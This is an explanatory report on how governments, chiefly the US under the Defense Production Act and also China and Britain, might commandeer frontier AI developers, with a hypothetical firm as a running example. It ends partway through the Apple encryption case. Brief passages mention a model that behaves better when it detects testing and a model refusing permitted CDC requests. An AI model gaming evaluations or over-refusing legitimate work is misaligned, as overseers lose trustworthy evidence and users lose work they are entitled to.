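# What happens when governments take control of frontier AI developers for national security

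## What it means to commandeer an AI developer

Governments have several legal means of making private companies serve national security. In past wars they have required companies to fill military orders first, rationed metals, told factories what to make and sometimes taken the factories over. Governments might now want to make similar use of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several companies in China. States already depend on them to some degree. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

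A government commandeers a firm when it uses legal compulsion, or the credible threat of it, to make the firm serve state ends it has not freely agreed to. A developer that sells its model to an army on terms both sides accept has not been commandeered, even if the army uses the model to kill. Threats count because a firm that expects to lose will often give way before the government issues an order. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, quotes James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who observed that sometimes "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage to achieve a result".

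Some cases are hard to classify. By July 2026 the White House had reportedly begun to decide which organisations could use restricted cybersecurity models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It called the arrangement voluntary, but people who spoke to the broadcaster CNBC disagreed (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). Whether this counts as commandeering depends on what would have happened to a company that refused, which outsiders rarely know.

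### Six forms of control

Suppose that a company called Larkfield has trained a frontier model and sells access to it to banks, hospitals and government departments.

Legally, the mildest step a government can take against an AI developer is informal pressure: threats, contract terms and requested pledges that change a firm's conduct without a binding order. For example, an official might tell Larkfield's chief executive that the company's export licences may run into trouble unless the army gets fewer restrictions on using the model. According to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, Michael, a senior official at the US Department of Defense (which the government has called the Department of War since September 2025), vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that do not cooperate. Pledges can look much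 friendlier. In September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Such a pledge amounts to commandeering only if the companies signed because they feared the consequences of refusing.

A priority order obliges a firm to fill one customer's order before everyone else's. If the navy places one with Larkfield and the servers are full, Larkfield must answer the navy's requests before a bank's. The government gets the same product as other customers, only sooner. American regulations call a priority order a rated order, and Schadlow calls it "skipping the line" in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*. The main American powers of priority and allocation come from the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950. US agencies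 have used the priority power routinely, for software as well as hardware.

Allocation goes further, letting the government decide who receives scarce materials, services or facilities, and on what conditions. For example, a ministry could reserve half of Larkfield's chips for weapons laboratories and tell the company which civilian customers may share the rest. During the Korean War, American officials used allocation to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers.

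A direction is a binding instruction about what a firm must make, change or stop doing. Larkfield receives an order to retrain its model so that it no longer refuses to pick bombing targets. The eCFR, the US government's online text of its regulations, gives milder examples, such as an order to stop producing an item or to divert materials from one purpose to another, and classes these "directives" as a type of allocation order. Distinguishing directions from other allocation orders is still useful because a government can ration a product without altering it, while a direction can extend to how engineers build it.

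In a requisition, the government compels an owner to hand over property or the management of a plant, usually with compensation. For example, soldiers occupy Larkfield's largest data centre for the length of a war, and the treasury pays rent. The Defense Production Act (DPA) originally included this power, which lapsed on 30 June 1953, according to Levin's (2025) written testimony to Congress.

The final form is nationalisation, a lasting transfer of a firm's ownership or control to the state. In Larkfield's case, Parliament buys out the shareholders and turns the company into a government laboratory. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relays a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated giving US sovereign funds a five per cent stake in each leading AI company. On its own, a stake that small would not be nationalisation,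 because it would bring the state some of the profits but very little control. Some proposals for nationalisation rest on grounds other than security. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the two companies into democratically controlled national laboratories if investors abandon them. Nationalisation also differs from centralisation, the merging of several developers' frontier work into one project. A government could own three laboratories and let them compete, or push three private ones into a joint programme.

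These six forms run from weak to strong in law, but a legally weaker form can have a larger effect. A priority order leaves Larkfield's model unchanged, whereas a quiet threat might persuade the company to abandon all its restrictions. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an analysis from mid-2026, treats formal seizure as the extreme end of a continuum and puts more weight on who has custody of a model, who may use it and who decides when to release it. In the first stage of escalation it describes for the United States, the government gains only visibility, through compulsory reporting, model evaluations and disclosure of large computing clusters. These duties change little about a developer's daily work, but officials learn from them what a model can do, and so what might be worth demanding later.

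### What a state might want from the company

A wartime government might want any of half a dozen things from an AI developer, some much easier to take than others. A steel mill is a simpler case because the government wants its steel.

Access to the model is the most obvious thing a government could commandeer. Customers normally use a model over the internet, on servers run by the developer or a cloud company. An agency that handles secret information will want the model inside its own secured networks, perhaps in a version that refuses fewer requests. The Pentagon has used dedicated "Claude Gov" models since March 2025.

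Computing capacity means the chips, data centres and electricity a developer needs to train and run its models. The same chips can train the next model, serve paying customers, run safety tests or be used by an intelligence service, so any capacity a government takes is lost to another use. Developers rent much of this capacity from a few very large cloud companies. The Cairo Review therefore predicts that developers, cloud providers and governments will all be involved in controlling releases. A government could also put pressure on Larkfield through its cloud provider, without sending Larkfield an order.

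A government could also take the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run and alter the model without the developer's help. Unlike most things that governments have requisitioned, weights are easy to copy. A shipowner loses the ship when the navy takes it, but if officials copied Larkfield's weights, Larkfield would still have its model and could keep selling it. It would, however, have no control over what anyone did with the copy.

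A copied frontier model loses much of its value within months, though, when a newer one appears, and a government needs the developer's staff to get the newer one. Much of what researchers know is tacit and has never been written down. A government can take a data centre by force but still lack this knowledge, because researchers can resign, or stay and do the minimum. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard on how far coercion can go, treats tacit knowledge as part of what makes the frontier fragile. The Cairo Review applies a similar argument to China, where a nationalised laboratory that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing.

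Developers also hold unreleased models, some still being tested and others that the company has decided to withhold. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. Unreleased models are especially attractive to an intelligence service because rival services do not have them.

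Control over release dates is valuable for the same reason. A government that delays a release can use the capability before its adversaries get it, or gain time to fix the weaknesses the model would expose. A government in a hurry might instead want its own forces to have the model before the developer has finished testing it. The Cairo Review concludes that control over release has become the main point of contention, ahead of ownership.

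### Where limits on use sit

Developers restrict what customers can do with their models, and a government that wants to remove a restriction has to know where it is. The US District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude.

The deepest safeguard is in the model itself. Engineers train it to follow human values and intentions more reliably, and this training also leads it to refuse certain requests, whoever makes them. The next layer is monitoring software, which tracks use as it happens and can sometimes intervene when it detects something harmful. The outermost layer is the usage policy, the contractual rules on what customers may do. The military version of Claude has less of this protection. Its monitoring software cannot intervene and only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. The usage policy for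 military customers is purely contractual. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model.

"Remove the restrictions" can mean three different demands. If the government wants Larkfield to strike a clause from the usage policy, lawyers can do it in an afternoon and the model's weights don't change. If it wants the monitoring software off, engineers must change the system around the model, and Larkfield may lose its main source of information about misuse. Removing a limit that was trained into the model is a much larger demand. Larkfield's researchers would have to produce and retest a new version, and they could not be sure in advance what else the retraining would change. Rozenshtein makes the same legal distinction between dropping contract terms and forced retraining, since a retrained model looks much more like a new product.

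A model may refuse a use that the customer's contract allows. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although nobody had meant to keep the agency from its work. Anthropic and its partners then adjusted the arrangement. A contract can also forbid a use that the model would carry out. Getting a clause deleted may therefore give a government everything it wanted, or the government may still have to ask the developer to retrain the model.

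### Alignment work and safety culture

Large language models can behave in ways their makers did not intend, and the danger grows when a model acts for long periods with little human supervision. Alignment work is research and testing meant to make AI models pursue intended goals and accept correction. It includes training methods, tests of whether a model deceives users or resists being switched off, and attempts to read a model's reasoning from its internal workings.

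Alignment is different from restrictions on use. If a model does exactly what its operator intends and the operator uses it to spy on dissidents, the alignment work has succeeded and the harm comes from the use. Deleting a clause from a usage policy therefore does not directly damage alignment. Alignment and use restrictions overlap in training, because the process that teaches a model to refuse certain tasks also shapes its general behavior. They also overlap when a developer restricts a use because it does not trust the model with it, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for resisting the Pentagon over autonomous weapons in early 2026.

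Safety culture is an organisation's habits of reporting hazards, listening to dissent and stopping work when something looks wrong. The phrase came into common use after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986. A Larkfield researcher might notice, for example, that a new model behaves better when it can tell that it is being tested. The test that exposed this is alignment work, while safety culture determines whether she reports it, whether her manager passes it on, and whether anybody delays the release because of it. A minister could protect the alignment work by ordering Larkfield to keep its alignment team and the team's share of the chips, but no order can make managers listen to the team. A company could keep all its safety staff and still lose the habit of acting on what they find.

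### Separating compulsion from secrecy and haste

Governments usually commandeer firms in secret and in a hurry. If safety then suffers, it is hard to tell whether the cause was the compulsion itself, the secrecy, or the wartime haste.

Compulsion, secrecy and haste could each do harm. Compulsion moves decisions from the developer to officials, who may know less about the model, and it may drive away staff who object. Secrecy brings compartmentalisation, which limits workers to the information they need for their own tasks, so the person who could recognise a hazard may never see the evidence. Secrecy also shuts out independent researchers. Haste shortens tests and discourages people from asking for a delay.

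Compulsion, secrecy and haste can each occur without the others. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes secret safety measures that the US government and AI companies were developing together, and mentions no compulsory order. Companies in a commercial race can be hasty without government pressure, and compulsion can slow a developer down, as when an official orders it to postpone a release. The effects of commandeering a firm should be compared with what the same firm would have done if left alone, which may not have been especially careful. The remedy also depends on which of the three causes the most damage. If it is secrecy, inspectors with security clearances might repair much of the damage, but they would help less if the problem were an impossible deadline.

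Direct evidence is thin, because as of early December 2026 no government is known to have taken over a frontier AI developer outright. Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, said in June that he had been telling other technology executives for six months that "we're going to be nationalized" (Fortune, 2026). The Cairo Review found that neither Washington nor Beijing had formally seized a developer by the middle of the year, although both were drawing the companies closer. In October the White House was considering whether to let the industry set up a self-regulatory body, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). In November *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) was still urging the American left to adopt expropriation as a goal.

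The remaining evidence is of several kinds, each useful for different questions. Statutes and court rulings show what a government may demand and what a firm may refuse, but not what officials will do under pressure. Economists can estimate the average effects of wartime direction or secrecy by comparing many affected firms or inventions with similar unaffected ones, but these comparisons cover things like aircraft and patents, which may be poor guides to AI. Case histories show how decisions unfolded inside particular firms and who objected. There are few of them, however, and compulsion, secrecy and haste tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The record of 2025 and 2026 concerns the actual companies and officials, but it is short and partly classified. Experimenters can retrain a model to meet a specific demand and measure what else changes. This isolates a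 cause better than any history can, but it cannot reproduce a frightened organisation in wartime. Formal models and scenarios show what would follow from stated assumptions about rivalry and state control, and their conclusions are only as good as those assumptions.

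## What American law allows the government to compel

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began, so that steel, copper and machine tools would reach weapons factories ahead of civilian buyers. The act is an awkward fit for a company that sells access to a model running on rented servers. Rozenshtein argues that the government's legal position depends almost entirely on what it demands. Decades of practice support some demands, but others would raise questions that courts have not yet decided.

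### Priority, acceptance and allocation

The compulsory powers are in Title I of the Defense Production Act, at 50 U.S.C. 4511. The president can require a firm to perform defence contracts before any others. He can also require "acceptance and performance" of those contracts by anyone he finds capable of carrying them out, so a firm cannot avoid them by refusing to sign. And he can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner, on whatever conditions and to whatever extent he considers necessary or appropriate for national defence.

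The president can use the Act without first declaring a war or an emergency. Its definition of national defence covers energy production, space, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, as well as the armed forces.

If the government wants to control the general distribution of a material among civilians, the president must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without causing appreciable hardship in the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) treats this finding as a condition for any use of Title I, but the statute requires it only for this kind of control. A single contract with Larkfield, the imaginary AI developer, would not require it.

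Officials have used the priority power much more than the allocation power. Baker, the former military appeals judge, describes the allocation power's broad wording as the kind that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching". He found that presidents have barely used the power since the Korean War. Courts have therefore had few chances to decide how far "upon such conditions" extends.

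### One rated order, from issue to delivery

Suppose the navy wants to use Larkfield's model heavily for a year to plan ship repairs, but Larkfield's servers are already full. The Commerce Department runs the priority system for most industrial goods and services, called the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (15 CFR part 700). The department lets the Pentagon place rated orders for approved defence programmes.

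The navy's contracting officer writes an ordinary contract and adds a priority rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that Larkfield must follow the Commerce Department's rules. Most rated orders are graded DO. The higher grade, DX, is for programmes of the highest national priority. DX orders take priority over DO orders, and both take priority over unrated orders.

Larkfield then has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order in writing, or 10 for a DX order. If it cannot meet the delivery date, it must say so and offer the earliest date it can meet. It cannot reject an order on the grounds that the servers are busy with a bank's work, since a conflict with unrated orders is not a valid reason.

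Section 700.13(c) gives Larkfield some grounds for refusing an order. It may refuse if the buyer will not meet Larkfield's regular terms of sale or payment, or if the order is for something it does not supply. It may also refuse to hand over an item that it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. But all of these grounds apply only "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", the department that runs the system, so Larkfield cannot count on them in a serious dispute.

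If Larkfield accepts, it moves other customers' jobs to make room. It can charge the navy no more than it would charge for a comparable unrated order. It also has to pass the rating on to its suppliers. The cloud company that rents it chips therefore receives a rated order too, and must put the navy's work ahead of other tenants' work if it can't otherwise deliver on time. If a supplier cannot or will not help, Larkfield or the navy can ask Commerce to intervene, and Commerce can issue a binding directive. Larkfield keeps its records for three years after delivery.

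Wilfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime, punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine would be trivial for a frontier developer, but its executives would take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, and a developer that still refused would risk being held in contempt. Charlie Bullock, who has analysed how the Act applies to AI systems, thinks a developer that objected would most likely comply under protest and immediately seek a temporary restraining order, which judges can sometimes grant within days.

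In return, the firm gets a liability shield under 50 U.S.C. 4557. Nobody can recover damages from Larkfield for an act or failure to act that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. For example, a bank would have no claim if its service slowed sharply because Larkfield had to serve the navy first. It is less clear whether the shield covers injuries caused by the product itself, a problem the chemical companies that made Agent Orange faced.

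### Gathering information

Title VII lets the government demand reports, inspect records and issue subpoenas when it needs information to administer the Act. The Commerce Department has long used this power to survey industries about their suppliers and spare capacity.

In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act in Executive Order 14110 to require companies training very large AI models to report on the training, on who held the model weights and how they protected them, and on the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. President Trump rescinded the order, which Republicans had called overreach, in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule requiring regular reports. Rozenshtein considers the reporting requirement far more modest than anything under Title I, because a company that files a report can keep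 selling the same model to the same customers.

The 2023 episode would still make it harder for an AI company to argue that the Act does not apply to AI at all, though the company could argue that a particular demand goes too far.

### The powers that lapsed in 1953

The 1950 Act had seven titles, and Congress renewed only three of them in 1953. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let the requisition power lapse, along with the powers to set prices and wages, settle labour disputes and control consumer and property loans.

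An official therefore cannot use the Act to fix the price of Larkfield's service or to stop its engineers from striking. The loss of the requisition power matters more, because it leaves the government with power over contracts and supplies. Title I lets the government place heavy demands on a company, but it does not expressly let the government take over the company's property or management. If a demand begins to look like a taking, the developer's lawyers can point out that Congress once granted that power and then let it lapse.

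### First place in the queue

The statute explicitly covers demands like the navy's ship-repair order, so the government hardly needs to argue that it has the authority. Rozenshtein treats that authority as well established.

Larkfield's best reply would be to show that the date is impossible to meet, or that the navy is asking for more capacity than the company and its suppliers have. That might win it a later date, but it would not cancel the order.

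The law is clear, but complying with it could delay safety testing. The Commerce rules require a firm to reschedule any operations that conflict with a rated delivery. Larkfield's safety tests run on the same chips as its customers' work, and the tests have no rating. If the navy's order fills the servers, nothing in the rules stops Larkfield from postponing the tests.

### The same model without its usage policy

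Suppose Larkfield's contracts forbid customers from using the model for mass surveillance, and the navy wants that clause removed. This demand is probably closest to what the Pentagon wanted when it threatened Anthropic with the Act in February 2026.

The government would argue that it is asking for an existing product, because the weights and capabilities are the same and only the contract terms differ. It could place a rated order on that basis, or it could use allocation and treat removing the clause as one of the "conditions" the president may set.

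Larkfield would answer that the restrictions are part of what it sells. It would say that no customer can buy the model without them, so the navy is asking for a new product, and Congress never clearly said that the government could order one. The Commerce rules help Larkfield because a buyer that rejects the usage policy is arguably refusing the seller's regular terms. That argument is weaker if Larkfield has relaxed the policy for other customers.

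Larkfield has another reply if the government relies on allocation. Under Commerce's rules, allocation is for cases where priority orders cannot secure enough supply, or would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the civilian economy. The navy can already use the model as much as it needs but objects to the terms, so it would have to explain why that disagreement counts as a shortage.

Bullock does not think either side's case is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein agrees that the question is contested, but he thinks the breadth of the allocation language arguably favours the government. That seems right if judges go by the statute's wording. A judge who gave more weight to allocation's past use, sharing out scarce goods, might well side with Larkfield.

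### A retrained model

Now the navy finds that the model refuses to help with surveillance, regardless of what the contract permits, and orders Larkfield to retrain it so that it no longer refuses.

The government's textual argument is that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item, which could cover retraining. Government practice also supports this argument, since, according to Baker, the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that a company can be forced to accept contracts for things it does not ordinarily make.

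Baker himself doubts that the Act can compel such contracts. If Congress had meant it to, he writes, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The Commerce rules also let a firm reject an order for a service it does not perform, unless the department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein adds the major questions doctrine, under which judges are sceptical when the executive claims vast authority from ambiguous words. He cites the Supreme Court's rejection of the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs as a recent example. The doctrine fits this case imperfectly, because Congress wrote the Act to direct industry and clearly granted some power to compel. It applies more strongly the further a demand goes beyond priority access to an existing product.

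The nearest precedents are the disputes over locked iPhones. In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI open a phone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. Apple would have had to write a version of its operating system without some of the phone's protections. It objected, arguing in part that forcing engineers to write code is forcing them to speak. The FBI then found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so no higher court ruled. In a drug case in Brooklyn, another magistrate judge refused a similar request, finding that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer".

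Both requests relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 statute that lets courts issue orders in support of their existing powers. The Defense Production Act gives the government a general power to make companies produce things, which the All Writs Act does not, so officials would have a stronger legal basis against Larkfield than the FBI had against Apple. But like the demand on Apple, the demand on Larkfield would make the company's own engineers build a version of its product that works against what the company designed it to do, and Rozenshtein thinks courts may balk at that even under the stronger statute.

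Larkfield could also invoke the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. If choosing how a model answers is an editorial decision, like a newspaper's choice of articles, then forced retraining makes the company express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some decisions by social media companies about what their algorithms show are protected expression. But several justices doubted how far the principle extends, and scholars disagree about whether it covers training a model. The government could reply that a model answering one navy analyst is performing a task, and that nobody would take its output for Larkfield's opinion.

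On the statute alone, Larkfield has a better case on retraining than on the usage policy, because a retrained model is closer to a new product. Larkfield might win outright on the First Amendment argument, or a court might never rule on it.

### Surrender of the weights

Last, the navy orders Larkfield to hand over a copy of the weights.

In one respect, the government is better placed to demand a copy of existing weights than to compel retraining, because copying requires no new research. The Act defines "materials" broadly, covering products, items of supply and technical information connected with their use. Officials could argue that weights fit this definition and that they may allocate them as they once allocated copper.

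Larkfield would reply that it sells answers from a model and has never sold the model itself, so an order for the weights demands an item it does not supply. The weights may also fall under the exception for things a firm makes only for its own use, which seems to fit unreleased weights especially well. Larkfield's reply is weaker if it already installs copies of the model on a customer's secured servers, because the government can then argue that delivering the weights is an existing service on slightly different terms.

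The Act's history gives Larkfield another argument. A rated order normally buys a firm's output, and the firm keeps the means of making more. If the navy took the weights, it would acquire the means of production and could keep using them without Larkfield. That resembles the requisition power that lapsed in 1953. Baker demanded clear wording for products a company does not ordinarily supply, and that demand applies at least as strongly to the weights.

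Even if the government won, it would probably have to pay. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property for this purpose. There is no agreed way to price a frontier model that will be out of date in months, and compensation would not restore Larkfield's control over the copy. The law on this demand is the least developed of all, so any prediction would be little more than a guess.

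### Taking over the company

A president frustrated by these arguments might try to seize Larkfield outright. In April 1952, facing a strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president could seize the mills only with authority from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that Truman had neither. The Defense Production Act still allowed requisitions at the time, but the government admitted that it had not met the conditions for them. Judges now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress has taken no position,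 and least when he acts against its will.

In Larkfield's case, Congress has authorized the navy's place in the queue. A seizure would probably fall near the other end, because Congress granted a power to requisition and then let it expire. The government could argue that Congress let the power lapse without forbidding its use, which would put the seizure in the uncertain zone. But Truman lost even though American troops were in combat, so an appeal to national security would not be enough by itself.

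The president could try an older statute, Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, which lets him place compulsory orders for articles or materials that the armed forces need and take possession of a plant whose owner refuses to fill them. Congress wrote it with factories and mines in mind. Larkfield would argue that access to a model is a service and that its offices and rented servers are not a plant, while the government would argue that the model is an article like any other. Even if the government could seize the offices, that would not settle whether the staff had to keep working there.

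### Whether the Act is still in force

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, and in the past two years Congress has renewed it for short periods. The Act lapsed on 30 September 2025, which left the power to issue priority ratings "in limbo", according to Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog on public procurement. Congress revived the Act in November and then extended it to 30 September 2026.

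The Defense Production Act did not lapse again on that date, because a stopgap spending law moved its expiry to 11 December 2026. The president signed the law on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) changes only the Act's expiry date. Officials continued to use the Act, and on 8 October the Department of Energy announced plans in *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) to spend up to $150 million under Title III, which finances production.

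In the first week of December 2026, the Defense Production Act's compulsory powers were in force but due to expire within days unless Congress acted again. A lapse would give an AI developer only limited protection. When the Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush kept military priority orders going under other laws, including section 18 of the Selective Service Act.

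A House bill, H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act, would renew the DPA for longer, until 30 September 2031, but with new limits. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April. Under the bill, the president could use Title I only to address a national emergency he had declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The committee text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would also limit government control of the general civilian distribution of any material to one year, with one extension of up to 180 days if the president personally reported to Congress that it was essential.

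The emergency requirement would give Larkfield only modest protection, because a president can declare a national emergency with a signature and dozens are usually in force at once. Officials would still have to connect their order to one of them, and a judge could examine that connection. The limit on civilian distribution would not apply to a demand aimed at one company's contract, and neither change would settle whether the government can order a product that a firm does not make. Even if Congress passed the whole bill, the arguments about usage policies, retraining and weights would be almost unchanged.

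The same limits appear in an amendment to the annual defence bill that went to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June. The House passed the bill in July by 216 votes to 212, with a renewal of the Act through 2031, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA*. One advantage of short extensions, the Congressional Research Service (2026) pointed out in February, is that they give members more time to consider substantive amendments.

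### Buying a share of the company

The government can also gain control through ownership, which avoids most of these legal questions. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare earth mining company, and became its largest shareholder. A month earlier the government obtained a "golden share" in US Steel as a condition of letting a Japanese company buy it. That single share lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or closing certain plants.

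A golden share in Larkfield could let the government veto release dates, foreign customers or changes to the usage policy. Because the company would have agreed to the veto by contract, it could not rely on the Commerce Department's grounds for refusal, and it would struggle to argue later that using the veto exceeded the government's authority under the Defense Production Act.

A bill in Congress, H.R. 7688, would limit equity investments under the Act. *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026) reported that a Senate defence panel wanted guardrails on the Pentagon's direct stakes, a board to oversee them and regular briefings. These measures deal with how the government invests. A developer that sold a stake because officials had threatened its export licences would still have to prove the threat, despite having signed a contract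 agreeing to the sale.

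## Comparable powers in China, Britain and the European Union

Chinese law defines companies' duty to help the state more broadly than the Defense Production Act does, and China is home to most of the leading AI developers outside the United States. British powers are narrower, but a British minister recently used one in secret against Apple, and the case is unusually well documented because of the litigation that followed. The European Union can tell some chip factories what to make first but has little direct power over AI developers.

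### China's duty to assist

Article 7 of the *PRC National Intelligence Law* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep its secrets. According to the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, the law does not name the intelligence services it empowers, but makes clear that they support Party rule and the state's economic and social interests.

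Lawyers disagree about how much Article 7 adds. On a narrow reading, "in accordance with the law" means officials may demand only what another statute already allows. The telecoms manufacturer Huawei has relied on this reading to argue that nobody can make it plant backdoors in its equipment. On a broad reading, the duty has no stated limit and could cover a user's conversations with a chatbot or even a copy of a model's weights. To hold officials to the narrow reading, a company would need a court willing to enforce it against the security services. China's judiciary is not meaningfully independent of the Communist Party, as Domino Theory's *New law prepares Chinese society for wartime crisis* notes, so the broad reading is the safer guide to what a developer would do if asked.

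### Mobilisation for war

Separate laws cover war and other emergencies. Article 51 of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) allows the state to requisition or expropriate equipment, premises and other property for defence mobilisation. Local governments must pay fair compensation, but only for direct economic losses. A developer whose data centre was requisitioned for a year might therefore be compensated for the rent but not for the model it was unable to train.

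Under China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010, the standing committee of the national legislature decides on a general or partial mobilisation, the president initiates it, and a mobilisation committee can then issue directives to businesses (Library of Congress, 2010). Thorne (2024), in *China’s National Defense Mobilization System*, told a US congressional commission that the authorities can requisition private as well as public resources, including in emergencies short of war.

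China's legislature approved a major revision of its defence law on 28 August 2026, and it took effect on 1 October. The new law lets the government place resources under its control as well as requisition them, and penalises those who refuse or deliberately delay, according to Onlinekhabar's *China’s new defence law allows mobilisation of civilian resources during war*. Datenna (2026), a company that analyses Chinese industry, lists telecoms, network security and defence research among the sectors that must provide services once a mobilisation begins. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Beijing is preparing a legal framework for mobilizing resources* describes a separate section on cyberspace, drones, artificial intelligence and information technology.

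Some of the duties apply in peacetime. The draft revision of China's National Defence Mobilisation Law that lawmakers circulated in April, *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026), required organisations to complete mobilisation preparations before any crisis and called for a system to supply the data needed for mobilisation. In practice, officials could ask a developer for an inventory of its chips, staff and models years before they took anything.

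### Party committees and small shareholdings

Chinese officials seldom need these statutes, because the Communist Party already has members inside the companies. The Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation wherever three or more members work together, and company law requires firms to provide the conditions for it to operate. In a private technology company, the Party committee gives officials a regular channel to senior managers, some of whom may be members, but it does not usually run the business.

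The Chinese state also buys "golden shares", stakes of around one per cent that come with unusual rights. In 2021 an investor linked to the internet regulator took one per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and a seat on its three-person board. ByteDance owns TikTok and is one of China's largest AI developers. State-linked investors have since taken similar stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba, another major developer. A director appointed through such a stake has less formal power than the US president has over US Steel, but he attends board meetings, and the other directors know he represents the state.

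### What Beijing has told its AI developers

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publicly summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip it sold to Chinese AI companies. In April 2026 China's state planning agency prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders.

The Chinese government's direct instructions to AI developers are known mostly through news reports based on anonymous sources. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travel to the United States. In March, The Information reported that some employees of the developer DeepSeek could not travel abroad freely and that its parent company was holding passports. In September, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator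 had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering one of Nvidia's newer chips.

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. The training run kept failing, according to the report, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training. If the report is right, informal encouragement was enough to change how a leading developer built its product, and the model was delayed by months. Neither DeepSeek nor the government has confirmed the report, and outsiders cannot tell whether the company felt free to decline.

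### Technical capability notices in Britain

British law has a formal procedure for ordering a company to change its product. Under section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the home secretary can give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, which requires the operator to maintain the ability to help carry out warrants. The notice can require a company to remove encryption it applied itself. The home secretary can also give a notice to a company abroad and require the company to act there.

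The minister must first consult the company and consider the cost, the technical feasibility and the likely number of users. She must also judge the notice necessary and proportionate. A Judicial Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance powers, must then approve her decision. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the head commissioner to decide instead. A notice lasts two years unless she renews or varies it. Section 255 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires the company to comply and bars it and its employees from revealing that the notice exists without the minister's permission.

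If Larkfield sold its chatbot in Britain, it might well count as a telecommunications operator, because the Act defines the term broadly. A notice could then require Larkfield to keep users' conversations in a form it could read and hand over. A notice ordering Larkfield to retrain the model to pick bombing targets would be much harder to justify, because notices have to help carry out a warrant or similar authorisation to obtain information.

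### The Apple case

Apple's Advanced Data Protection is an optional feature that keeps the encryption keys for most of a customer's iCloud data only on the customer's devices, so Apple cannot read that data even when it receives a valid warrant.

On 7 February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the home secretary had served Apple with a notice in January demanding a blanket capability to view fully encrypted material, including that of users outside Britain. The capability would cover every account, though police and intelligence agencies would still need a warrant to use it on a particular person, as Computer Weekly explained. It would weaken security for all users even so, because a company that can open one account on request has to keep the means of opening all of them.

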